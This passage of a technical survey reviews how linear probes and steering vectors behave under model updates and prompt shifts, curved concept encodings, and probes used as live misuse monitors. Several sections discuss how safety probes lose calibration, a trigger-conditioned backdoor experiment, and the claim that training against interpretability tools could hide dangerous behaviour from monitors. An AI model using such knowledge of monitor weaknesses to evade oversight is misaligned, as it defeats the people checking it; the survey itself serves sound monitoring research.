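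A drop in AUROC can also mean that the model has changed what it represents as true. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on invented documents, and the models began to treat unrelated made-up companies and people as real. Truth probes from the original Qwen3-14B separated real entities from fictional ones with an AUROC of 0.84 before the fine-tuning and 0.65 after it. In Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC only fell from 0.84 to 0.82, although that model's answers had become about as credulous as Qwen's.

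### Why the ranking can survive when the threshold fails

Let w be a probe's direction, with length one, and let δ be the difference between the average unsafe and average safe activations in the successor. The gap between the two classes' average scores is

w · δ = |δ| cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and δ. Even at 35°, the probe keeps 82% of the largest gap any direction could give. If both classes' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and d is the gap divided by that spread, then AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe trained on the distilled Llama itself scored 0.930. Reducing its d by the factor cos 35° predicts an AUROC of about 0.886 for the base model's probe, and the measured value was 0.897. A large rotation therefore costs only a few points of AUROC, unless it also increases the spread of the scores.

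Retraining may also move every activation by the same vector m, which adds w · m to every score. This leaves the AUROC unchanged, but even a modest shift can substantially change how many inputs a fixed threshold flags. If benign scores are normally distributed and the threshold flags the top 1% of them, raising the scores by one standard deviation makes it flag about 9%.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, ran 18 tests of frozen probes on public model updates, with thresholds set to flag 1% of benign prompts. In 11 tests, the false-alarm rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet no probe's AUROC changed by more than 0.006 in any test. Thresholds can also become too lenient. After Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the probe caught 37% of harmful prompts,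 down from 74%, while its AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

This failure is easy to repair without new labels. Shire and Kim ran stored benign prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold to flag the top 1% of the new scores. That brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine tests in the first phase of their study.

A threshold set on one dataset can fail on another even when the model stays the same. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, then applied it to toxic prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench. On the same base models, it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts.

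Moving the threshold does not help when the scores of the two classes overlap. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe flagged 35% of these benign prompts and 59% of the toxic ones. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that flagged 5% of the benign prompts would catch only about 15% of the toxic ones. The probe's AUROC on these prompts was 0.669, barely above the 0.640 of a classifier that used only the text. Part of what the probe learned seems to be what harmful requests sound like, and retraining the model did not change that.

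## Steering vectors applied to new prompts

A probe may detect a concept through a cue that the model doesn't use. Steering instead tests how the model's behavior changes when a researcher alters its activations. If a concept has the same vector in every context, a vector made from one set of prompts should also work on others. Steering experiments are therefore relevant to whether linearly encoded concepts extrapolate more reliably, although few of them measure the encoding independently.

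### What a contrastive vector assumes

In the most common method, the researcher collects pairs of texts, typically the same question x followed by an answer that shows the target behaviour (y⁺) or one that doesn't (y⁻). The steering vector is the average difference between their activations:

v = (1/n) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) analyses the ideal case, in which the activations in every pair differ by the same vector. Averaging the differences then recovers that vector exactly. A classifier's weights may point in the same direction but have a different length, so a researcher who steers with them must find the right strength separately.

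In practice, the members of each pair also differ in other ways. Averaging cancels random differences but keeps any that regularly accompany the behaviour.

### The first systematic test

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering on 40 datasets of two-choice questions. Most datasets covered a trait or opinion, such as wanting more power or subscribing to utilitarianism, and contained 1,000 questions written by a language model. They steered two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, and randomised which letter, A or B, marked the answer that showed the trait.

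They measured a model's preference for that answer as the difference between the two letters' *logits*, the scores a model computes before turning them into probabilities. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is the *steerability*, and a negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the trait.

Average steerability was high for some datasets and near zero for others, and it varied widely between questions in the same dataset. In several datasets, almost half of the questions were *anti-steerable*, Tan and colleagues' term for questions with a negative slope.

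Much of this variation depended on irrelevant details. In some datasets, the vector worked better when A marked the trait, and in others when B did. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", its effect also depended on which one expressed the trait. Both biases appeared even though the training pairs were balanced, which should have cancelled the letters out of the average.

A simple model shows how steering can have a positive average effect but move half of the questions the wrong way. Suppose steering raises the preference for the trait answer by q and the preference for A over B by p. The preference for the trait answer then rises by q + p when A marks the trait and q − p when B does. With q = 1 and p = 1.5, the effects are 2.5 and −0.5, which average to 1 if each letter marks the trait in half of the questions. If the later layers responded to the vector identically on every prompt, q would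 be zero, because the vector would shift the preference between A and B by the same amount whichever letter marked the trait. To steer answers toward the trait, the later layers therefore have to combine the vector with information about which letter marks it, so that the same shift in the activation has different effects on the output.

### Transfer to changed prompts

To test transfer, Tan and colleagues added a sentence to the system message or the user's message that encouraged or discouraged the trait, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." They made vectors under one version of the prompt and applied them under another. Steerability under the original and changed prompts had a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen, but average steerability was lower under the changed prompts.

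These correlations are weaker evidence of reliable transfer than they look. They are calculated across datasets, so a vector that does nothing under either prompt counts towards a high correlation. The shift was also mild, since the questions and answer format stayed the same. Transfer was somewhat worse when the added sentence had changed the model's unsteered behaviour more, with correlations of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. This is a drawback because steering is meant to produce behaviour the model doesn't normally show.

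Tan and colleagues point out that successful steering on familiar prompts is evidence only of local linearity, since any smooth function is nearly straight over a short enough range. Transfer to different prompts tests the stronger claim that the concept has the same direction everywhere. Steerability was correlated between the two models (0.769 on the original prompts), so it seems to depend more on the behaviour and its dataset than on the model.

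Later studies mostly confirmed that steering is unreliable. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested three other steering methods and found that all three failed easily when the model or task changed. In the experiments on long conversations, a vector that made a model more likely to answer yes had the opposite effect after a conversation about chakras.

### Geometric predictors of reliability

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) investigated why some behaviours are easier to steer than others. It used 36 of the same datasets and the same Llama model, with 250 training pairs and 500 test questions per behaviour.

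Two properties of the training activations predicted how well steering worked. One is *directional agreement*, the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference vector and the steering vector. The other is the separation between positive and negative activations along the steering vector, measured as the distance between their means divided by their spread. Both had statistically significant rank correlations with the average effect and with the share of anti-steerable questions.

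Braun also calculated the ratio of a typical difference vector's length to the length of the average difference vector. Difference vectors that point in different directions partly cancel, which makes their average shorter. If the difference vectors all have the same length, the average cosine is one divided by this ratio, which gives the second row of the table.

| Measure | Most steerable behaviours | Least steerable behaviours |
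|---|---|---|
| Length of a typical difference ÷ length of the steering vector | about 2 | above 4 |
| Implied average cosine with the steering vector | about 0.5 | below 0.25 |
| Average change in logit difference | 2.12 to 3.15 | small, sometimes negative |
| Anti-steerable questions | 9.5% to 22.5% | about half |

Raising the logit difference by 2.12 to 3.15 multiplies the odds of the trait answer by about 8 to 23. So the best vectors have a large effect, although even they typically lie about 60° from the individual differences.

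The lengths of the differences varied by similar proportions in steerable and unsteerable datasets. Braun therefore attributes the failures to inconsistent directions rather than to some questions needing a larger shift than others. Braun concludes that one constant shift is too simple to approximate how the model represents many behaviours.

The correlations are compatible with this conclusion but do not establish it. Braun applied each vector at its original length, so behaviours with more cancellation were also steered less strongly, which would lower the average effect regardless of how they are encoded. The share of anti-steerable questions is better evidence, because weaker steering should not by itself reverse the sign of the effect.

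Low agreement also doesn't imply that a behaviour lacks a direction, because averaging over enough pairs cancels independent noise. In an earlier version of the work, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) leave open the possibility that the training data are the problem.

Braun tested this by making vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, some with added instructions or worked examples. The vectors had pairwise cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours, and no kind of prompt was clearly best. Braun takes this as evidence that unreliable steering comes from the model's representation rather than the prompts. But the instructions and examples also made the activation differences more similar to one another without making steering more reliable. A likely reason is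 that every positive prompt then contains the same added text, which makes the differences similar whether or not that text captures the behaviour. High similarity between the differences is therefore not enough for steering to work.

The study also does not show that the unsteerable behaviours were linearly decodable, because Braun fitted and tested the linear classifiers on the same 1,000 activations, in a space of 4,096 dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear classifier can usually separate even randomly labelled examples perfectly. This could explain why linear discriminant analysis completely separated the positive and negative activations even for a behaviour that was hard to steer, and why logistic regression left only a little overlap.

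### One vector in place of fine-tuning

The best case for steering far beyond the training data comes from *out-of-context reasoning*, in which a fine-tuned model draws conclusions that no single training example contains. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied this by fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B with *adapters*, small sets of added weights. An adapter on a single layer added nearly the same direction to the activations at every token they examined, even in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

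They then trained single steering vectors from scratch by gradient descent on the fine-tuning examples. The table shows what they trained on and held out.

| Task | Training examples | Held-out test | Result with one vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Choices between a risky and a safe option, without labels saying which was which | Describing its own attitude to risk | At least as good as fine-tuning |
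| Locations | Distances and directions from a city with a code name to other cities | Naming the city and answering questions about it | At least as good as fine-tuning, in a few middle layers |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a function with a code name | Describing the function in words and in code | At least as good as fine-tuning |
| Backdoor | Risky choices when a trigger is present, safe ones otherwise | Reporting that it has a trigger | Failed, as did fine-tuning |

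In the first three tasks, the held-out questions differed in kind from the training examples, so this is a much harder test than adding a sentence to a prompt. On the function and location tasks, adapters on all layers had almost no effect on the held-out questions, while the simpler interventions worked. Wang and colleagues suggest that restricting the adapter to one layer prevents overfitting.

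Their tentative explanation is that the model already has a representation of a city such as Tokyo, which its later layers use both for distances and for other facts. A vector that moves the code name towards this representation would then improve all the related answers. For cities and functions, they added the vector only at the code name, so they tested it on new questions but not at arbitrary points in a text.

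However, the result is weak evidence that each concept has one natural direction. For the functions, the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with the obvious contrastive vector, which is the activation for the real function minus the activation for its code name. Vectors from different training runs also had low cosine similarity with one another. Gradient descent can find any vector that makes the later layers produce the right answers, and there seem to be many. The study also did not compare linearly and nonlinearly encoded concepts.

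### Three explanations of failure

When a steering vector fails, the vector may contain a confound, the concept may have no single direction, or the later layers may respond to the vector nonlinearly.

A confound enters the vector when another feature is more common in one half of the pairs. If the encoding is additive, the difference of means is

v = a + (p₊ − p₋)b

where a is the concept's vector, b is the confound's, and p₊ and p₋ are the shares of positive and negative examples that have the confound. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives the example of an age vector made from prompts such as "young woman" and "old man", which also changes the person's gender. If 80% of the old people and 30% of the young people in the prompts were men, the vector would contain half of the gender vector. The remedy is to balance the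 pairs, but *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that imbalances in topic, style or length can remain even in a dataset balanced for known confounds.

If the concept has no single direction, balancing doesn't help. When the vectors for two topics are equally long and at right angles, their average has a cosine of only 0.71 with each, and the cosine falls further with more such topics.

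The remaining explanation concerns how the model uses the activation. If F turns an activation into a preference for an answer, the effect of steering is

F(x + αv) − F(x)

Even if the steering vector v represents the concept exactly, the effect of adding αv can depend on the input x or stop growing as α increases. Conversely, a large enough α can produce the desired answer even when the resulting activations are unlike any the model normally computes.

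### Evidence that separates the explanations

Applying a steering vector to prompts where the concept and a confound would have different effects can reveal the confound. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) does this for logical reasoning, where models judge whether one statement entails or contradicts another. If most of a model's wrong answers give the same label, a vector from wrong answers to right ones also points towards the other label. Applying it to a different logical rule can reveal whether it improves reasoning or merely favours one answer. The letter bias that Tan and colleagues found is a different problem, because it persisted after balancing. It probably arises in the later layers, although imperfect cancellation in the training activations could also contribute.

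In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a concept's direction changes between questions or only appears to because of noise. They made five pairs of contrasting instructions for each concept and applied each pair to 100 questions. If the five difference vectors agree on each question but their shared direction changes between questions, the change is not just noise. Their measure of this change, *granularity*, had a correlation of −0.46 with the best steering performance they could find. This supports the view that some concepts lack a single direction, but granularity accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in performance.

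Robertson and colleagues argue that a useful single vector often exists but that researchers miss it by fixing the layer and strength in advance. They needed about 40% fewer trials to get close to the best result when they searched only the layers where the differences agreed most. This only partly revises the pessimistic reading of the earlier work, because Tan and colleagues had repeated their search over layers for the worst datasets and almost always found the same best layer.

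*Curveball Steering* (2026) also reports evidence that directions change. It divided the activations for one behaviour into clusters and found that each cluster's steering vector was far from the overall one. Clustering can exaggerate such differences because it groups activations that share the same random deviations. A stronger test would check whether each cluster's vector steers new questions from that cluster better than the overall vector does.

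Some results suggest that steering can fail because of the vector rather than the later layers. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards five kinds of moral concern. The average response rose almost linearly with steering strength for care, fairness and sanctity (R² above 0.97), but was nearly flat for authority and loyalty. Steering along ten finer directions, which a separate network had extracted from the activations, did change the model's responses on authority and loyalty. The later layers could therefore respond to those two concerns, but the overall vectors were a poor way to produce that response. The linear trends are weaker evidence that steering affects all answers similarly, because an average can rise steadily while many individual answers move the other way.

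Other results suggest that the later layers affect whether steering works. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied the model's final output step directly to activations from earlier layers and checked whether it already gave the right answer. Across 24 concepts in five models, a concept's best accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect. In Gemma-2-2B, a small neural network could recover the next item in sequences such as the days of the week from layer 5, but the output step could not until layer 18. Steering had no effect at layer 13 but worked at layer 24.

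Billa interprets the gap as nonlinear encoding, but a linear probe might have succeeded at earlier layers, because the output step is only one fixed linear readout and a probe could use different weights. The results show more directly that a layer can contain information even when adding a vector there doesn't change the answer. Steering at late layers may also work only by raising the right word's score, without changing the model's later computation.

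In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered one model to put verbs into the past tense and another to translate English into Spanish, using prompts whose worked examples they had scrambled. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical difference between the activations for scrambled and correct prompts. Vectors about as long as that difference did almost nothing. Replacing the activation at one layer with the one from the correct prompt had less than 2% of the effect of replacing it at that layer and all the remaining ones. One reason may be that later layers can still get information about the scrambled examples from earlier tokens.

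By contrast, a small edit did change what a model computed when the model had been trained to write down its progress through a sequence of moves. Shih and colleagues altered the model's internal value for the current state but left the written text alone. The model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind.

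The backdoor experiment is the clearest case of a fixed vector whose effect depends on context. Wang and colleagues added the same vector to the last token of every prompt, but the model chose the risky option only when the trigger was present, with close to 100% accuracy on new examples of the training task. The effect disappeared when they restored the original model's attention queries, which determine what information the last token receives from the rest of the prompt. The vector was useful here because the later layers responded to it differently depending on context.

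These results show that each explanation can apply, but not which one accounts for most of the failures on the trait datasets. One could find out by directly training a vector for each behaviour that contrastive steering fails to change, then testing it on new questions. If the trained vector worked, the failure would have come from the contrastive pairs. If only separate vectors for separate kinds of question worked, that would suggest the behaviour has no single direction, although later layers that respond differently to each kind of question could produce the same result.

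## Concepts encoded along curves

Researchers who steer with a fixed vector assume that a concept has the same direction everywhere, but this has been shown to be false for a few concepts. Weekdays, months and ages lie along curves in several language models. Because researchers know the shape of these activations, they can use them to compare linear and curved methods, but most have tested only the values they used for fitting.

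### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues used *sparse autoencoders* to search for curved encodings. These networks are trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. If a model stores a concept on a circle, the autoencoder tends to learn many vectors that point to different parts of the circle. The researchers therefore grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. They looked for groups that don't reduce to something simpler, such as two independent quantities, like latitude and longitude, or features that never occur together, like breeds of dog.

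Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, a small early language model, one held the weekdays, one the months and one the years of the 20th century, each in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months.

To test whether models compute with these circles, the researchers used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, so a model can have them and still be unable to do the arithmetic.

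For the two larger models, they fitted a linear map from the activations to points on a circle, with day k at (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7). They then moved an activation to another day's point and set its components outside the circle's plane to their average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. They also tried points at other distances from the centre, up to twice the circle's radius, and concluded that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day.

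The method used to find the plane affected how well it transferred between layers. At layer 8 of Mistral, a plane fitted directly to the task left the new answer ahead of the old one by 2.58 logits, and the plane from the autoencoder left it ahead by 2.01. At layer 6, the same directly fitted plane had almost no effect, while the autoencoder's left the new answer ahead by 2.32. Both methods assumed a circle, so curvature can't explain the difference.

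### Whether a circle is linear

An earlier version of the paper started a dispute about whether these features are nonlinear, since a circle needs two dimensions but lies in a flat plane. Under Anthropic's definition, the features count as linear only if each point on the circle lies on a ray from zero and its distance from zero measures the feature's intensity. GPT-2's circles roughly fit this definition because their radius grows with intensity, making the whole shape more like a cone.

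Under this definition, each weekday has its own direction, so a linear probe for Tuesday can work. If the model simply adds the weekday's vector to the vectors for other concepts, the probe should also work on new combinations of concepts. But a researcher can't infer the direction for Wednesday from the directions for Monday and Tuesday without knowing that the days form a circle.

Anthropic suggested testing whether such a feature is continuous or a collection of separate directions by checking whether "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test in the plane they had found from the weekday names alone. "Very early on Monday" lay towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" lay towards Tuesday.

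### Straight lines and rotations

Suppose a network places the seven days evenly around a circle of radius one, 51.4° apart, with Monday at 0° and Thursday at 154.3°. The straight line from Monday to Thursday comes within cos 77.1°, or 0.22, of the centre. The table shows points along this line at intervals of a third of its length. Each interval would be one day if the encoding were straight.

| Distance along the line | Distance from centre | Angle | Nearest day by angle | Intended day |
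|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.39 | 21.5° | Monday | Tuesday |
| Two thirds | 0.39 | 132.7° | Thursday | Wednesday |
| The whole line | 1.00 | 154.3° | Thursday | Thursday |
| One third beyond | 1.64 | 159.3° | Thursday | Friday |

Extending the line past Thursday never reaches Friday. The angle of points along the line stays below 167.1°, while Friday is at 205.7° and the halfway point between the two days is at 180°. If a model uses the angle to determine the day, as Mistral seems to, a stronger push in this direction should keep producing Thursday.

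A rotation by 51.4° takes every day to the next, including Sunday to Monday:

(x, y) → (x cos 51.4° − y sin 51.4°, x sin 51.4° + y cos 51.4°)

If the circle is exact, three days are enough to locate it, and the rotation then predicts the other four. This curved encoding therefore extrapolates to days not used in fitting, for the same reason that Fourier coordinates extrapolate on periodic targets. Adding a fixed vector fails, but the rotation is still a linear operation, since it multiplies the activation by a matrix.

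### Steering along a fitted curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared steering along straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They prompted the model for the weekday, month, letter or age a given number of steps after another. They recorded the activation at layer 28 just before the answer, reduced it to its 64 leading principal components, and averaged over prompts with the same correct answer. They fitted a *cubic spline*, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through these averages.

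They fitted a second curve, the behaviour curve, to the average probabilities the model gave each possible answer. If the two curves match, values that are far apart along one should also be far apart along the other. The table gives the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the behaviour curve. It also gives how far the model's answers were from the behaviour curve during steering (lower is better).

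| Concept | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying, along the curve | Straying, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

When the researchers steered along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they steered along a straight line, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, which they call "teleportation". In the circle example, Tuesday or Wednesday is the nearest day for only the middle 29% of the line, which could explain the jumps.

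The steering comparison gives the curve two advantages. Straight steering replaced the entire activation, whereas curved steering replaced only the 64 components and kept everything else from the prompt. The curve also passes through the average activation for every value, and the outputs for the same values define the behaviour curve. Comparing the spline with a path of straight lines joining successive averages would show whether the curvature between them matters.

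A test in the opposite direction avoids some of these problems. Wurgaft and colleagues started from a straight path and adjusted the activations until the model's answers followed the behaviour curve. The resulting paths lay closer to the activation curve than straight lines did. For weekdays, the share of variation explained was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. Weekdays provide the clearest evidence because, for the other concepts, the researchers also penalised activations of unusual length, which may itself favour a curved path.

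### Two curved quantities at once

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied curved encodings of quantities that the model has to infer. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched that distribution. Activations for means from 300 to 700 lay along one curve when the standard deviation was fixed at 100, and activations for standard deviations from 20 to 200 lay along another when the mean was fixed at 500.

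A linear classifier identified which of nine means the numbers came from with an accuracy of 0.87 in the first layer and 0.99 in the last, so the mean is linearly decodable even though its encoding is curved. But a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 became less accurate on higher pairs, such as 400 and 450. Sarfati and colleagues attribute this drop to the curve. But if they kept the probe's threshold fixed, accuracy would also drop on a straight line, because 400 and 450 are both above a threshold between 300 and 350. AUROC would have separated the two explanations because it doesn't depend on a fixed threshold.

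Steering halfway from 300 to 700 along a straight line gave predictions with the intended mean of 500 but a standard deviation well above 100. Steering along the curve kept the standard deviation close to 100. The straight-line predictions were too wide for the target, but the model's predictions also widened without steering when the numbers in a prompt switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700. They took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

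The researchers also tested whether the two curves combine by addition. They predicted the activation for a new pair of mean μ and standard deviation σ as

c(μ, σ) ≈ c₀ + [c₁(μ) − c₁(500)] + [c₂(σ) − c₂(100)]

where c₁ and c₂ are the fitted curves and c₀ is the activation for a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. This is the additive rule that lets curved encodings extrapolate to new combinations. Here the predictions clearly missed the true averages, so the effect of the mean on the activation seems to depend on the standard deviation. The curvature of each quantity does not explain this failure, since the rule allows the curves to have any shape.

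### Curves for behavioural traits

A trait such as power-seeking has no obvious sequence of values to fit a curve through. *Curveball Steering* instead maps each activation into a space of quadratic or cubic combinations of its coordinates, adds a fixed vector there, and approximately converts the result back to an activation. The same vector therefore shifts different activations by different amounts and in different directions. The table compares this method with ordinary steering in two small chat models. The first four rows give the rise in the probability of the target answer, in percentage points, and the last four give the rise in another model's rating of the trait, out of 100.

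| Trait | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Llama-3.2-1B, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Accepting correction | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
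| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |

Curved steering did better in seven of the eight comparisons on two-choice questions, but in only three of the eight on open-ended writing. The paper's claim of consistent improvement is therefore too strong.

The researchers also steered artificial points on surfaces whose curvature they controlled. The curved method came about as close to the target as the straight one, or closer, in 72.9% of conditions, and its advantage was mostly on the more sharply curved surfaces. This supports the idea that curvature harms straight steering, but it doesn't show that the traits lie on curved surfaces. The paper's evidence for that is a ratio of the length of the shortest path between two activations to the straight-line distance between the corresponding points in an autoencoder's compressed space. A flat encoding that the autoencoder had shrunk to a third of its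 size would score 3 and look curved.

Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that the uneven effects of fixed steering vectors come from assuming a flat geometry. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. They keep straight directions but drop the assumption that these are orthogonal. In their account, directions in superposition overlap, so a steering vector for one concept also shifts others, and whether those shifts help or hinder depends on the starting text. Their experiments on 100 concepts fit this account, so uneven steering alone doesn't show that an encoding is curved.

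### Values left out of the fit

Most of these experiments only interpolate, meaning that they move between fitted values. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their splines exactly through the average for every weekday, month, letter and age, so they held out no values. In *Curveball Steering*, each trait is either present or absent, so there is no further value to predict. Sarfati and colleagues did estimate the classifier's direction for a mean of 350 from those for 300 and 400. But this is still interpolation, and they had trained all the directions together on data that included examples of 350.

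Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (*MAxBench*, 2026) refitted splines with some weekdays missing, and these steered the model less well than splines fitted to all seven. A missing weekday still has a neighbour on either side, so this too is interpolation. Among the ten methods they compared, splines were competitive for the two ordered concepts tested, days and years, but no method consistently beat prompting the model.

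The best test of extrapolation comes from image generation. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, prompted the FLUX.1 image models for five ordered stages of a concept, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. They learned a curve γ and a function e that gives an activation's position along it. To move an activation x forward by α, they added

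γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x))

If γ is a straight line, this vector is the same for every x, as in ordinary steering. The curve and a fixed direction were each fitted to the first three stages, then used to steer towards the last two. The curve produced images closer to those two stages, while the fixed direction overshot and caused visual artefacts.

So a curve can extrapolate better than a single direction when the encoding bends, at least over two further stages. A stronger linear baseline would use only the last fitted step, from slightly wavy to wavy, instead of one direction for the whole range. The difference between curves and lines may also shrink farther from the fitted range. The splines that Wurgaft and colleagues used for ages have no curvature at their ends, and such splines are usually extended as straight lines.

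These experiments compare two steering methods on the same curved encoding, which is analogous to comparing linear and nonlinear probes. They don't test whether concepts encoded along curves extrapolate worse than those encoded along straight lines. To test that, researchers would need to take several numerical quantities in one model, some with straight encodings and some with curved ones, withhold the highest values of each, and fit the same kinds of probe to every quantity.

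### Concepts that linear tools miss

The choice of concepts may bias any comparison of linearly and nonlinearly encoded concepts. Beren Millidge (2023), in *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, collected evidence that networks encode most features linearly, but also warned that this impression could be wrong, because people may only be able to recognise linear features and so miss strongly nonlinear ones. Millidge added that training a model against interpretability tools could push dangerous behaviour into nonlinear encodings that the tools don't detect.

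Nonlinear encodings may also be rare. A commenter on the post argued that they are fragile when many concepts share the same space. For example, if a later layer responds to the square of a score s, switching on a concept that adds 1 to s raises the response from s² to (s + 1)². The increase is 1 when s starts at 0, but 3 when interference from another concept has already raised s to 1. With a linear response, the increase is 1 in both cases.

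Engels and colleagues don't know why their search found so few circles. They suggest that their clustering may have been too weak, that other features may need more than two dimensions, or that there may not be many circles to find. Their autoencoders also rebuild activations by adding vectors, so the search is more likely to find encodings that combine by addition. The curved concepts that researchers have studied most, such as weekdays and ages, have an order known in advance, which fitting a spline requires.

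Researchers usually study a concept only after a linear probe has worked on familiar data, and this selection could bias a comparison of linear and nonlinear encodings in either direction. Strongly curved concepts are left out because linear probes fail on them, which removes the cases where linear probes do worst. Slightly curved concepts are included because they are nearly straight over the training range. If their probes later fail on new values, those failures are counted against linear encodings.

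## Probes as monitors of deployed models

A company that monitors live traffic has to detect requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons, even if the model encodes those concepts in ways that don't suit linear probes. The inputs may also be thousands of times longer than the monitor's training examples. Studies of such monitors mostly bear on the claim about the probe, because they compare probes without measuring how the model encodes the concept. They also show how much a monitor's performance depends on *pooling*, the rule that combines token scores into one score for the whole input.

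### Cost and shift in live traffic

Companies use probes mainly because they need little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a linear probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate monitor would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

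Live traffic differs from a probe's training data in several ways at once. Users paste in whole code repositories, and some conversations become harmful only after several innocent turns. New users arrive through other products and ask about different topics. Developers also replace the model, which can make a probe's threshold unsuitable even when the probe still ranks inputs well.

### The test on Gemini

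Kramár and colleagues included most of these shifts in one test. They trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. This concept is hard to isolate because security professionals and students ask similar questions for legitimate reasons.

Nearly all of the 3,175 training examples were short prompts, and only 41 were multi-turn attacks. The ordinary benign prompts for training and testing came from different Google products. To make long test inputs, the researchers surrounded short harmful or benign requests with related code repositories. The benign long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The test set also included benign conversations about security, written to resemble attacks that build up over several turns. The researchers chose each probe's threshold using only short prompts, so both the threshold and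 the direction had to generalize beyond them.

The simplest probe takes the average of a linear score over all n tokens:

f = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

Another linear probe uses the same trained weights but keeps a running average e, in which each new token counts for half, and reports its highest value:

eⱼ = ½(w · xⱼ) + ½eⱼ₋₁, f = maxⱼ eⱼ

The *attention probe* learns which tokens to weight most heavily. It passes each activation through a small MLP, giving yⱼ = MLP(xⱼ), and then computes

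f = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ · yⱼ)(vₕ · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ · yⱼ) ]

For each of several *heads* h, the learned vector qₕ sets the weight of a token and vₕ sets its score. The rolling-window probe computes the same kind of weighted average inside every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. For one head, with αⱼ = exp(q · yⱼ), this is

f = maxₜ [ Σⱼ αⱼ(v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ αⱼ ], where j runs from t − 9 to t

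Kramár and colleagues chose this design, with ten heads, for their further experiments. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. The table gives the share of benign inputs each monitor flagged and the share of attacks it missed.

| Monitor | Flagged: benign long inputs | Flagged: benign security conversations | Missed: attacks in long inputs | Missed: multi-turn attacks | Weighted error |
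|---|---|---|---|---|---|
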